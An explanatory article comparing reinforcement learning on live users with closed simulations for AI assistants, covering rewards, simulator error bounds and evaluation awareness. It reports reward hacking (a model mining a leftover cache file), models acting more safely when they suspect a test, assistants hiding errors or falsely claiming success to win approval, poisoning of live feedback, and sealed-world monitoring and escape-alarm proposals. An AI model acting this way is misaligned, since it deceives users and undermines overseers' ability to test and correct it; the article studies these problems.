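# Training AI on real users or in simulation: can live feedback replace closed environments?

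## What it means to train on real users or in a simulation

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. An AI assistant is a language model that people talk to and increasingly ask to do tasks for them, such as answering a customer, booking a flight or changing a computer program. Its developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then train it further on judgments of how well it works. Those judgments can come from a closed simulation, records of past use, or live reactions from users. Few companies rely on live reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), published by the code-editor company Cursor, reports that most providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label answers, and give users a new model only every few months. The choice of source matters for alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what people want, because it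 determines what the model gets better at.

### How a reward changes a model

The usual method for this further training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer, as long as the answers it gives can be scored.

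In an example from Jain, Cursor's editor suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or ignores it. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model learns this threshold from the rewards without an explicit rule, and rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would move it to 50%.

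The general formula behind the update is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the action, π for the probability that the model takes that action, R for the reward and J for the average reward. To raise the average reward, the developer moves the weights in the direction that makes each action more probable, in proportion to the reward it earned. The average on the right side of the equation is taken over actions that the model took with its present weights. Data produced by the same version of the model that is being updated is called on-policy data. After one update, the old answers come from an earlier version of the model, so the developer needs new ones.

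Rewards usually come from a reward model, an automatic check or an LLM judge, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers all three. A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict which of two answers paid raters will prefer. It gives each answer a score R such that the probability of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 0 is σ(R₁ − R₀), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An automatic check compares a final answer with the known solution. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output, usually using a description of what to look for.

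Automatic checks work well where they exist, as with final answers in mathematics and unit tests (small programs that test other programs) in code. Most of what people ask of an assistant has no such check. For these tasks, feedback from humans or other models remains the main source of reward, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Both substitutes are fragile. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that a reward model's scores are comparable only between answers to the same question. This follows from the formula above, which uses only the differences between scores. LLM judges can be badly overconfident, change their verdict with the order of the options, or be misled by a single inserted fragment of text.

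A model under training tends to find such weaknesses. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows the usual pattern. As training went on, models scored higher and higher with the judge that trained them, but eventually lower with a better judge that was not used in training.

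### One coding assistant under three regimes

In closed training, an assistant that edits software practises in a simulated environment, with no live contact with real users or outside systems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the company's own assistant, Composer, this way on a large scale. Each attempt runs in a separate virtual machine that holds a code base. The model has much the same tools as in the product, and a duplicate of the product's backend supports the tools that need it. Some traffic can still reach the internet through a filtering proxy, so the environment is not completely closed. The model attempts each task several times, the system scores the attempts, and the update favours the better ones. The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with further terms for coding style and communication.

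The tasks can be artificial too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working code base that has a large set of tests. The model under training must then rebuild the feature, and the tests supply the reward. Reward hacking can still occur in training without real users. On one such task, the model found a leftover cache file from a type-checking tool and used it to recover the signature of a deleted function.

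Closed training often has no user beyond a written task description. When a task needs conversation, developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user in training or testing. Closed training yields on-policy data because each new version of the model makes its own attempts and the simulated user responds to that version. However, the tasks and the simulated user's character stay the same until the developer changes them.

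The weak point of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a model or a user behaves in simulation and in real use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The model can also contribute to the gap. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake and then behaves differently. This is a developer's remark in an interview and not a measurement, but if it is right, even a perfect simulation of the user would not fully close the gap.

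Training on records replaces the simulation with stored conversations or events that the model being trained did not cause. For the coding assistant, these might be last month's conversations. The users are real people, but they were talking to an earlier version of the assistant or to another company's product. For example, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model from Meta's Llama family on material from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. The reward comes from ratings in the log or from what the user wrote next. The new model can't change the log, so the data is easy to inspect and filter before training, but if the model gives an answer no earlier model gave, the log contains no reaction to it.

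Live training means repeatedly updating a deployed model on the reactions and outcomes that its current version produces among real users. The next version may reach those users within hours; Jackson and colleagues report an interval of about five hours for Composer. The data is on-policy or nearly so, as in closed training, but the model's behaviour also changes the people who supply the data. If an update makes the assistant's explanations longer, later reactions will be to long explanations, from users who have got used to them, and will exclude people who gave up on the product. Users may also change what they say if they know that models learn from it. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback in that case.

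An A/B test compares versions of a model on randomly divided groups of real users. It differs from live training because it measures the models without changing their weights, so developers can use it on a model trained by any method. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an A/B test on three versions of Meta's chatbot, two of which they had trained with a reward model built from users' past reactions. Real users supplied those reactions and took part in the test, but the model did not update as they used it.

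### The signals that real use yields

Nearly every action an assistant takes is followed by a result, such as a user's reply, an error message or a passing test. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as possible training signals. These signals differ a good deal in what they measure.

Explicit feedback is a rating that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. It is easy to read and scarce. In the data of Han and colleagues, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart from the user, and the hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, often as a way of saying goodbye. (Han and colleagues call the hearts an implicit signal. But someone who holds down a message and picks a heart is rating it deliberately.)

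Implicit feedback is a reaction that someone else interprets as a rating, such as a complaint, a repeated request, or an edit that a programmer keeps. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example. A user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no, the assistant replies with a full sentence, and the user answers, "I said YES or NO only." The user gave no rating, but the reply shows that the answer failed and how to fix it. Wang and colleagues handle these two kinds of information separately. A scoring model reads the reaction several times and gives a score of +1, −1 or 0 each time, and the majority score becomes the reward. If the reaction contains a usable correction, the scoring model also turns it into a short hint, and training moves the assistant towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the hint.

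Users retry a request with feedback far more often than they praise an answer. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.51% were new attempts at a request with some feedback attached, while 1.25% expressed satisfaction. These retries can be hard to interpret, because a repeated request may mean that the answer was bad or that the user has thought of something better to ask. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on the content of such follow-ups helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

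An outcome signal records what happened in the world, as opposed to what someone said about it. Outcome signals are similar to implicit feedback, such as a programmer keeping an edit. But the programmer may have kept the edit without looking at it closely, whereas whether the code still runs a month later is a fact about the code itself. Outcome signals tend to arrive late, and for many requests, such as a letter of condolence, it is hard to say what outcome would count.

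Some feedback comes from events that no user controls. If an assistant forecasts rainfall, river levels or an election result, developers can eventually score the forecast against what happened, and charming the user does not improve the score. Such events are plentiful, but they cover only a narrow part of an assistant's work. They can't show whether a reply was considerate or a refusal was justified.

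### When approval and outcome disagree

Approval is a sufficient reward only if people approve of good work and nothing else. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a case where simulated customers also approved of failed work. A small language model worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. In one experiment, the tasks came from τ²-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers and a database records whether it did what they asked. The customers saw only the conversation, and the judge, a separate model, saw only the customer's request and reaction. The judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

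A judge that read the customers' messages better would not have caught these failures, because the customers did not know the work had failed. Kongsilp also found a different fault, which a better judge can learn to avoid. An early version of the judge mistook politeness for praise, reading "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with a confidence above 0.9. Failures that get into the training data also do lasting damage, because they teach the model to repeat them. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping test, the larger the share of failures among the accepted attempts, the worse the model ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81). The customers and shoppers were simulated and the models very small, so the 80% figure does not show how often real customers give thanks for failed work, but the same problem can arise whenever a user cannot check the result.

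The agent in this experiment did not have to deceive anyone. But a model that is rewarded for being thanked can also get thanks by misleading, flattering or steering people. Winning approval in these ways is a form of reward hacking called feedback gaming, and researchers have produced it in experiments with simulated users.

### Three questions in one

Whether live feedback can replace simulation is really three questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

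One question is whether real data is closer than simulated data to what the assistant will meet in use. Live data has an obvious advantage here, and records of past use have a weaker one that fades as people and products change. Researchers still need to measure how much simulated users differ from real ones, and in what ways, which requires comparing the two on the same tasks.

Real data does not necessarily make a better reward. If a customer gives thanks for a failed job, the data accurately records what the customer said, but the thanks are a bad reward. Testing a reward requires training a model on it and then measuring the model by a standard that was not part of the reward. This is simple in a benchmark whose database shows whether the job was done. It is much harder in a product, where the customer reactions that supply the reward are often also the only available measure of success.

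In the strict sense, replacement would mean that a developer could drop the closed stage altogether. More faithful data and a better reward would not settle whether this is possible, because simulation has uses besides supplying rewards. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated environments, and it runs each live update through its own test suites before users receive it. Wang and colleagues present their system as a way to train an agent "simply by talking" to it, but they tested the personal version on simulated users.

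## The arguments for live data and for closed worlds

Cursor's engineers trained on real users because the user is the hardest part of the environment to simulate. Jackson and colleagues consider coding much easier to simulate faithfully than robotics, but a language model that plays the user unavoidably adds modelling error. Training on real use removes the need for a simulated user.

This is the narrowest argument for live data and probably the best one. Supporters of live data also argue that people's needs change after release, that real users supply more data than paid raters could, and that a model may behave differently in an environment it recognises as fake. The case for closed worlds is mostly about control. A developer can repeat a situation, stage a dangerous one and check what really happened, without putting a customer at risk.

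### Errors in the simulated user

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward over the situations a model meets, and in a conversation the situation is mostly what the user has said. If a simulator supplies those words, the model gets better at talking to the simulator. For example, if a simulated airline customer always has the booking number, an agent can score very well without ever learning how to help a traveller who has lost it, and the problem won't appear in the training scores.

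Small errors of this kind can add up over a conversation. Suppose that at each turn the simulator's reply differs from a real user's by at most δ, where δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Over T turns, the gap between simulated and real conversations as a whole is then at most

1 − (1 − δ)^T

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, a model's average rewards in simulation and in real use can differ by at most this amount. With δ = 0.02, the limit is 0.02 for a single exchange and about 0.33 for a 20-turn conversation.

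That is a worst case, and most models will come nowhere near it. But training favours whatever behaviour scores well in the simulation, including some that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. The argument for real users is therefore weak for one-off questions and stronger for long tasks with a lot of back and forth. Its strength also depends on the size of δ.

### Change after release

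A model that stays fixed after release can become outdated as the world changes. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the examples of hardware that fails, a pandemic that changes how people live, and a scientific discovery that leads to a series of new technologies. A fixed system may not detect any of these changes, whereas one that keeps learning could adjust to them.

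This is a good argument for fresh data, which doesn't have to come from live training. When a programming library changes, the developer of a coding assistant can give the model the new documentation, install the new library in the simulated environment, or retrain on last month's conversations. Live training has a clearer advantage when the users change. Jackson and colleagues expect people to hand over longer tasks and come back only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. They also point out that live data from one organisation could fit the model to that organisation's way of writing code, which general benchmarks can't do.

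However, a model that updates every few hours will also adapt to changes that last only a few hours. If a network fault slows everyone's tools for an afternoon, users will complain more, and some of those complaints will count against answers that were fine.

### The scale of use

Each of Cursor's live updates draws on billions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Reading one billion of them at 250 words a minute would take about 6,000 people a full working day. Paid raters can't match that volume, and ordinary use also includes unusual requests that nobody would think to give them.

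Much of this data carries very little information, however. Jackson and colleagues describe the live objective as noisy and say that progress takes large batches. Suppose, for example, that 10% of conversations contain a complaint and that a better version of the model would bring this down to 9.7%. By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 155,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small product may never collect that many, although a large one can do so quickly.

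More data also reduces only random error. A hundred times as many conversations cut it to a tenth but leave systematic error unchanged. If customers thank an agent for work that has failed, as the simulated customers did in Kongsilp's experiment, a million more thank-yous will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A few hundred conversations in which an expert checked the result could be more useful.

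### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both work on reinforcement learning, make a much broader case for training on experience, meaning data that an agent produces by acting in its environment and observing the result. They think AI systems have nearly used up what they can learn from human text and judgments in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. They also expect any fixed method of generating artificial data to fall behind as the model improves, while experience keeps pace. They imagine agents that learn over months or years, such as a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity and adjusts its advice to long-term trends.

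The reward would change as well. At present, an expert typically judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it caps performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They want grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. Exam results could serve as the reward for a language tutor, and measured tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. Human reactions can be grounded too. A person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

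Silver and Sutton's main example of success is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The proof checker is a closed environment with an exact reward, like the board games and video games that earlier systems mastered. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that those earlier systems did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards. Their examples therefore support learning by trial and error over imitation, but it is a prediction that this will also work with vague rewards in the open world.

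The prediction depends on finding a suitable reward. No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and produce one number. In the simplest version this would be a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a measured signal and each w says how much it counts. For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Learning then happens on two levels. The agent acts so as to raise r, while the user's expressed satisfaction adjusts the weights, so that a little human feedback can steer a lot of independent learning.

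This proposal leaves the hardest part of alignment unsolved, because a capable agent can raise every one of these signals in ways the user would hate. It could raise the step count by tampering with the tracker, or by pressuring the user to walk while ill. Adjusting the weights only selects one reward from a large family based on these signals. If every reward in that family leads to bad behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough, a better way to choose among them doesn't help. The user's satisfaction, which is supposed to correct the weights, is also open to feedback gaming.

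Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward as they go. The reward would change when people showed concern, before much harm was done, much as managers revise a target when they see staff gaming it. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. Developers already work in roughly this way. When an agent in a boat-racing game collects points by going round in circles, the developers change the reward and train again.

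But this kind of correction works only if the mistake is visible and reversible. An agent that is good enough at planning can avoid correction by hiding its behaviour. Training it to avoid human concern could make this worse, because it would get the same reward for hiding the behaviour as for stopping it. Some actions also do their damage before an update can prevent it.

One reply is that if a reward can teach a model that correct answers are good, it can presumably also teach it that cheating is bad. That seems right for cheating that someone detects, but it gives little reason to expect the same for undetected cheating, which is the concern here. Developers could also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would weaken the incentive for long-range manipulation, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes Silver and Sutton's agents attractive.

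The objection applies most directly to future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's assistants learn much of theirs from human text, including politeness and cooperation, and further training adjusts that behaviour. So the objection doesn't show that a few live updates will make a coding assistant start scheming, but it does show that accurate measurement alone is not enough reason to trust a reward taken from the real world.

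Silver and Sutton themselves list some safety risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also think AI progress could be slowed by the time it takes to gain real-world experience. A drug trial, for example, can't finish overnight. Progress on software assistants would be slowed much less, since Composer's users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour.

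### What a closed environment offers

In a simulation, the developer can go back to exactly the same starting point, which makes rewards much easier to interpret. Suppose that a model attempts one task four times and scores 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting the average of 0.4 gives −0.2, −0.2, +0.4 and 0, so training favours the third attempt. The subtraction removes the difficulty of the task from the comparison. A live conversation happens only once. If the user says thank you, the developer can't tell whether the answer was good, the question was easy or the user was in a cheerful mood. It takes many conversations for these differences to even out, which is one reason live training needs so much data.

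Simulation can also supply situations that are rare or dangerous, including dangers that have never occurred and so are absent from live data. Suppose one conversation in a million contains an instruction that would destroy a company's only backup. A service with ten million conversations a day would see about ten such cases, each with a real backup at stake. In simulation, a developer can create thousands of them and vary the wording, the user's authority and the warning signs.

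The designer of a simulation can also record the true outcome. A simulated shop's database shows whether the agent issued the refund, whatever the customer believes. But the record covers only what the designer thought to include. This database doesn't show whether the customer understood the explanation or felt badly treated.

Jackson and colleagues turn this last argument around. In simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark exposes it. Real users have work to do and will object, so each attempt at reward hacking becomes a kind of bug report. They add that this works only if the reward captures what users want. Users must also be able to see the failure. A programmer will notice when the assistant stops editing files, but may not notice a security hole for a year. A simulation with a hidden test for the hole is better at catching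 that kind of mistake.

Closed training also limits the model's influence over its own future data. If a live model teaches its users to expect flattery, their changed reactions will train later versions. A simulated user starts every conversation unchanged, but this also lets a model exploit the same quirk in that user thousands of times.

Mistakes in simulation are harmless to outsiders only as long as the environment stays isolated. In 2026, agents in supposedly isolated tests and training runs reached real systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. Making an environment realistic can make it harder to isolate. An agent that will use the internet in its job needs something like the internet to practise on, and the easiest way to provide it is to let some real traffic through. A developer can still repair a leaky environment, disconnect it or do without it for some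 tasks, but live training always requires contact with real people and systems because that contact supplies the data.

### Do models notice that an environment is fake?

In simulation, a model that always behaves well earns the same reward as one that behaves well only when its surroundings look artificial, so training there can't favour the first over the second. Cassano's remark that Composer sometimes recognises a fake environment suggests that this problem isn't just theoretical. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have mostly studied it in tests of finished models.

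Models carry information that separates tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers inside a network as it processes text. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a probe can succeed because test questions have a tidier style, and a model may carry this information without using it.

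Models' written reasoning is more direct but less complete evidence. The benchmark *SayDo* (2026) gives models hazardous tasks, some in a single chat turn and others in which they control a simulated robot and see the results of their actions. When their reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6% of hazardous robot episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained no sign of suspicion, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to support a conclusion. The models seldom remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

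Models behaved more safely when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected one and in 39% of the others, and the other two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) showed the same pattern. If this pattern holds more widely, simulated tests make robots look safer than they will be in use. But the comparison doesn't show that suspicion caused the caution, because an obviously dangerous task could prompt both. Suspicion can also lead a model to guess wrongly what the tester wants. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse, then decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and did it.

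The measured rates also depend heavily on the method, so a single percentage for how often models recognise tests means little without details of how it was obtained. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models, when asked, can often tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. But the choice of model used to write the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results, enough to change which model ranked as most aware. A question that drew out one model's awareness very well could do little better than chance on another.

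Still, the problem has spoiled at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested so often that the tests seemed unreliable.

This favours live data for training, but only to a limited extent. Live training takes place in real use, so if a model behaves worse there, its users can react. That helps with everyday situations and with faults that users can see, but developers still have to stage rare and dangerous situations, and a model may identify an unusually dramatic request as a likely test.

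### Worlds that hide the simulation

A model recognises a simulation partly because its training data describes simulations, AI laboratories and safety tests. Some alignment researchers have therefore proposed withholding this knowledge. In a 2022 proposal, an agent grows up with other simulated agents in a sealed simulation, or simbox. Its world contains no computers, and any powerful devices the story needs work by magic, so nothing suggests that a world could run on a machine. The developers watch whether the agent helps the others or tries to dominate them, and most information leaves the simulation only when they end it and study the results. They would train a design in the real world only after it had passed many such trials.

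The extra cost looks small at first. If developers need N training runs to find a good design anyway, they can do them all in sealed worlds and then add one real run. If a model the size of a human brain needs 10¹⁶ operations a second and 30 years of experience (about 10⁹ seconds), the added run takes 10²⁵ operations, which large developers can afford.

This calculation leaves out the resources needed to build the world. Language models learn quickly because people have already written so much, but most of that text would reveal the secret. A sealed world needs its own history, books and conversations, and producing them could require simulating a whole society for a long time. Supporters reply that the agent can learn without such a library, from its own experience in the simulation, as game-playing agents do, and that many copies can gain experience in parallel. The disagreement is largely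 about what kind of AI people will build. A rich game world might be enough for an agent that learns mostly by acting, but today's assistants depend on text.

It is also unclear how much the trials would show. A village of simulated neighbours may be enough to expose a callous agent, but not to show how it treats strangers or a rival group. An agent in a world with few resources may not show ambitions that it would show in a rich one. The hardest case to test is an agent that improves its own intelligence. Developers could give the simulated world a potion that makes the agent cleverer, but they would have to supply the improvement themselves, and they can't supply a discovery that nobody has made yet. An agent might also learn to look kind because the others reward it for doing so. To rule this out, developers would have to examine its reasoning as well as its behaviour.

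A 2026 proposal revived the idea for frontier language models. Existing models would write a complete and consistent body of text about an invented world unlike ours, and the new model would train on that text alone. For real work, its operators would give it only the facts each task required. A second model would monitor the new model's reasoning and stop the run if the new model began to suspect it was in a simulation. The developers would also build a fake outer world that was easier to break into than the real one, so that an escape attempt would set off an alarm.

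The plan assumes that a very capable model would eventually see through the invention, so it depends heavily on the monitor. Measurements of evaluation awareness give reason to doubt that a monitor would notice, because some models show little of their reasoning and others may not write their suspicions down. A monitor could read the network's internal state instead, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would rank a harmless passage above a suspicious one three times in ten. The invented text could also carry traces of the human writing behind it, from which a clever model might reconstruct our world. Someone who stole the weights could tell the model the truth and run it without a monitor.

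Training in a sealed world also makes an assistant less useful, because a model that knows less about real people can do less for them. Abandoning real text would mean giving up almost every current use of language models. Researchers can use a sealed world to study an agent's general dispositions, such as whether it exploits the weak, but the agent can't learn there what a particular customer means by an ambiguous request. So even supporters of sealed worlds would need to expose the agent to real life later, and it would have to keep behaving well after the change.

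### What live training exposes users to

Live training exposes users to model behaviour that nobody has seen at scale before. Jackson and colleagues check each Cursor update against test suites because an update can turn out worse in unexpected ways, but the suites are designed to find the faults that their designers thought of. Releasing a new version every few hours also leaves no time to observe slow effects, such as programmers losing track of how their own code works. By the time such an effect becomes visible, users may have worked with hundreds of versions, and it will be hard to tell which one caused it.

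Users may not know that they are part of live training. Someone who accepts a product's terms may understand that the company collects data without realizing that the assistant could behave differently in the afternoon because of how other customers reacted in the morning. An ordinary software update also changes a product, but its developers usually choose the change. In live training, developers choose the reward, and the assistant's behaviour changes in response to what users do.

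Privacy is a further problem. Conversations with an assistant can contain a company's source code, a medical worry, or the name of a colleague who never consented. A developer can delete a conversation from a database, but if the trained model can reproduce part of it, removing that part from the weights is much harder. The risk is lower when training only makes the model's own answers more or less likely than when it uses the user's words directly, though answers often repeat what the user typed. Training on records raises the same concerns, but a developer working with last month's conversations has time to inspect them and remove sensitive material. With a five-hour cycle, automatic filters have to do almost all of that work.

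Asking users for consent helps, but it changes the data, because banks and hospitals are more likely to refuse than hobbyists. If they do, the model learns from the users who agreed and then serves everyone, which weakens the claim that live data matches real use.

Some users will also try to corrupt the training. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it had posted abuse, which the company attributed to a coordinated attack by some users. People got some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, so the case is not a clean example of corrupted learning, but it does show how quickly a hostile group can find a public system that reacts to what people tell it.

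Such attacks are easier because explicit feedback is scarce. In the chatbot data of Han and colleagues, about one message in a thousand received a heart. At that rate, ten million messages produce about 10,000 hearts. A thousand coordinated accounts could match this by giving ten hearts each, all to the one kind of answer they wanted to promote. Complaints and repeated requests are more common, so an attacker would need more of them, but they are just as easy to fake. A developer can limit each account's influence and discard suspicious patterns, but these filters will sometimes discard feedback from a real group of users with an unusual need, whose reactions a simulation is especially likely to miss.

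## What theory says about optimising a human response

Training on real users avoids the errors that build up over a long simulated conversation, but the reward depends on what people can see, whether the model has changed their minds, and who responds. Mathematical results exist for most of these problems, but they rest on simplified models of people, so their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

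### How errors in a simulated user add up

The main result about imperfect simulations, the simulation lemma, compares the total reward that one policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns in a simulation and in the real environment. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) connects the lemma to conversation by treating the user as the part of the environment that determines what situation follows each of the assistant's replies. A user simulator approximates that part, and the lemma bounds the difference in total reward that the approximation can cause.

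Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the exact constants. Suppose a conversation has H turns and each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulated reward for a turn. Let ε_T be the largest error in the simulated user's next move, which is the sum of the differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible reply. The two total rewards then differ by at most

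ε_R · H + ε_T · H(H − 1)/4

Reward errors affect only the turn in which they occur, so their total effect grows in proportion to H. Wrong replies from the simulated user change the situation at every later turn and can lower the reward at each one, so their total effect grows roughly with the square of H.

This limit applies to a policy that the developer has already chosen. Training chooses a policy by how well it performs in the simulation, which may overrate that policy and underrate a better one. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulation can fall short of the best policy for real users by up to twice the limit.

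Suppose the simulated reward is off by 0.02 per turn and the simulator puts 2% of the probability on the wrong replies. The same 2% is missing from the right replies, so it counts twice and ε_T is 0.04. Over 5 turns, the reward errors contribute 0.1 and the behaviour errors 0.2. Doubling the sum gives a limit on lost reward of 0.6 out of a possible 5, which many developers could tolerate. Over 50 turns, the contributions are 1 and 24.5, and the limit is 51 out of a possible 50. That limit is uninformative because even a policy that earned nothing would satisfy it.

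The formula exaggerates somewhat because it adds a fresh 2% at every turn, even after the simulator has misplaced all the probability. Lobel and Parr avoid this with the reasoning behind 1 − (1 − δ)^T, where each turn can misplace only 2% of the probability that still matches. Their tighter limit is about 38 out of 50 after doubling, which is still too weak to be a useful guarantee.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their limit as it stood before doubling, so no general argument can do much better. In a customer-service version, real customers have a 2% chance of walking out at each turn and never come back, while simulated customers always stay. After 50 turns, about 64% of the real customers have gone. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train simulators, because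 better analysis won't shrink the gap.

Errors matter less in most conversations, because a user who misreads one answer can ask again. The lemma also counts a simulated "thanks" in place of a real "thank you" as an error, though the difference rarely matters. But the simulator's error may be far higher than 2%. Suh and colleagues describe language models that play users as almost predictable, whereas real people skip steps, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated. If the simulator always gives one reply and real users give it half the time, 50% of the probability is misplaced.

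Training on real users reduces ε_T to zero, which leaves only the reward error. By the tighter limit, a live reward would have to be off by 0.06 per turn to be about as bad as the simulator with 2% errors over 5 turns, and by 0.38 per turn over 50 turns. This strengthens the case for real users in long tasks, but it assumes that the users stay the same as the model changes and that the reward error stays small. Training on approval can break both assumptions.

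### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant with a reward model built from people's choices. Earlier analyses assumed that raters see everything the assistant does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when raters see only part of it, such as a log of the assistant's commands.

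In this model, a rater sees only part of each of two attempts, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to choose the one that seems better. The developer wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. RLHF then learns how good an attempt looks instead of how good it is, even with unlimited data.

An attempt that looks better than it is has an overestimation error, and one that looks worse than it is has an underestimation error. Averaged over everything a policy does,

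apparent quality = true quality + overestimation − underestimation

If the policy that looks best to the rater has higher apparent quality but lower true quality than the policy that is actually best, the rater must overestimate the best-looking policy's quality more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They call the extra overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the reduced underestimation overjustification, because the policy gives up real quality to make its work look good.

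They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software. In the first example, the assistant can hide error messages from the user. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. When the user is trusting, hiding errors earns the most reward. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the assistant can switch on a long log that the user would rather not read. A very suspicious user rewards the assistant for doing this, so making raters more suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general.

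The theorem holds even when raters are careful. Ratings would be accurate if the rater knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, because someone who knows that an assistant hides errors won't trust a clean log. The policy is harder to know in live training, where it may change several times a day.

A developer could try to correct for what raters miss, but Lang and colleagues show that even a developer who knows exactly what raters believe after seeing each log can't always work out what the raters want. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the developer can learn only an average value for the two cases from the ratings. In four small tests with artificial raters, ordinary RLHF never produced the best policy. A version that allowed for the missing information produced it three times, once by luck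 according to Lang and colleagues.

### A false report of success

Lang and colleagues leave out assistants that tell the user how the work went, though most assistants do this. An invented example shows what approval rewards when they do. An assistant completes 70% of its tasks. Users approve 90% of the successes it reports and 30% of the failures it admits. When it falsely claims success, they approve 90% of the claims they believe and 5% of those they see through.

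An honest assistant earns an average approval of

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

An assistant that always claims success earns the following, where q is the share of false claims that users notice:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × [0.9(1 − q) + 0.05q] = 0.90 − 0.255q

If users notice 20% of false claims, lying earns about 85% approval and training favours it. If they notice 95%, it earns about 66% and training favours honesty. The break-even point is

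q = (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.05) ≈ 0.71

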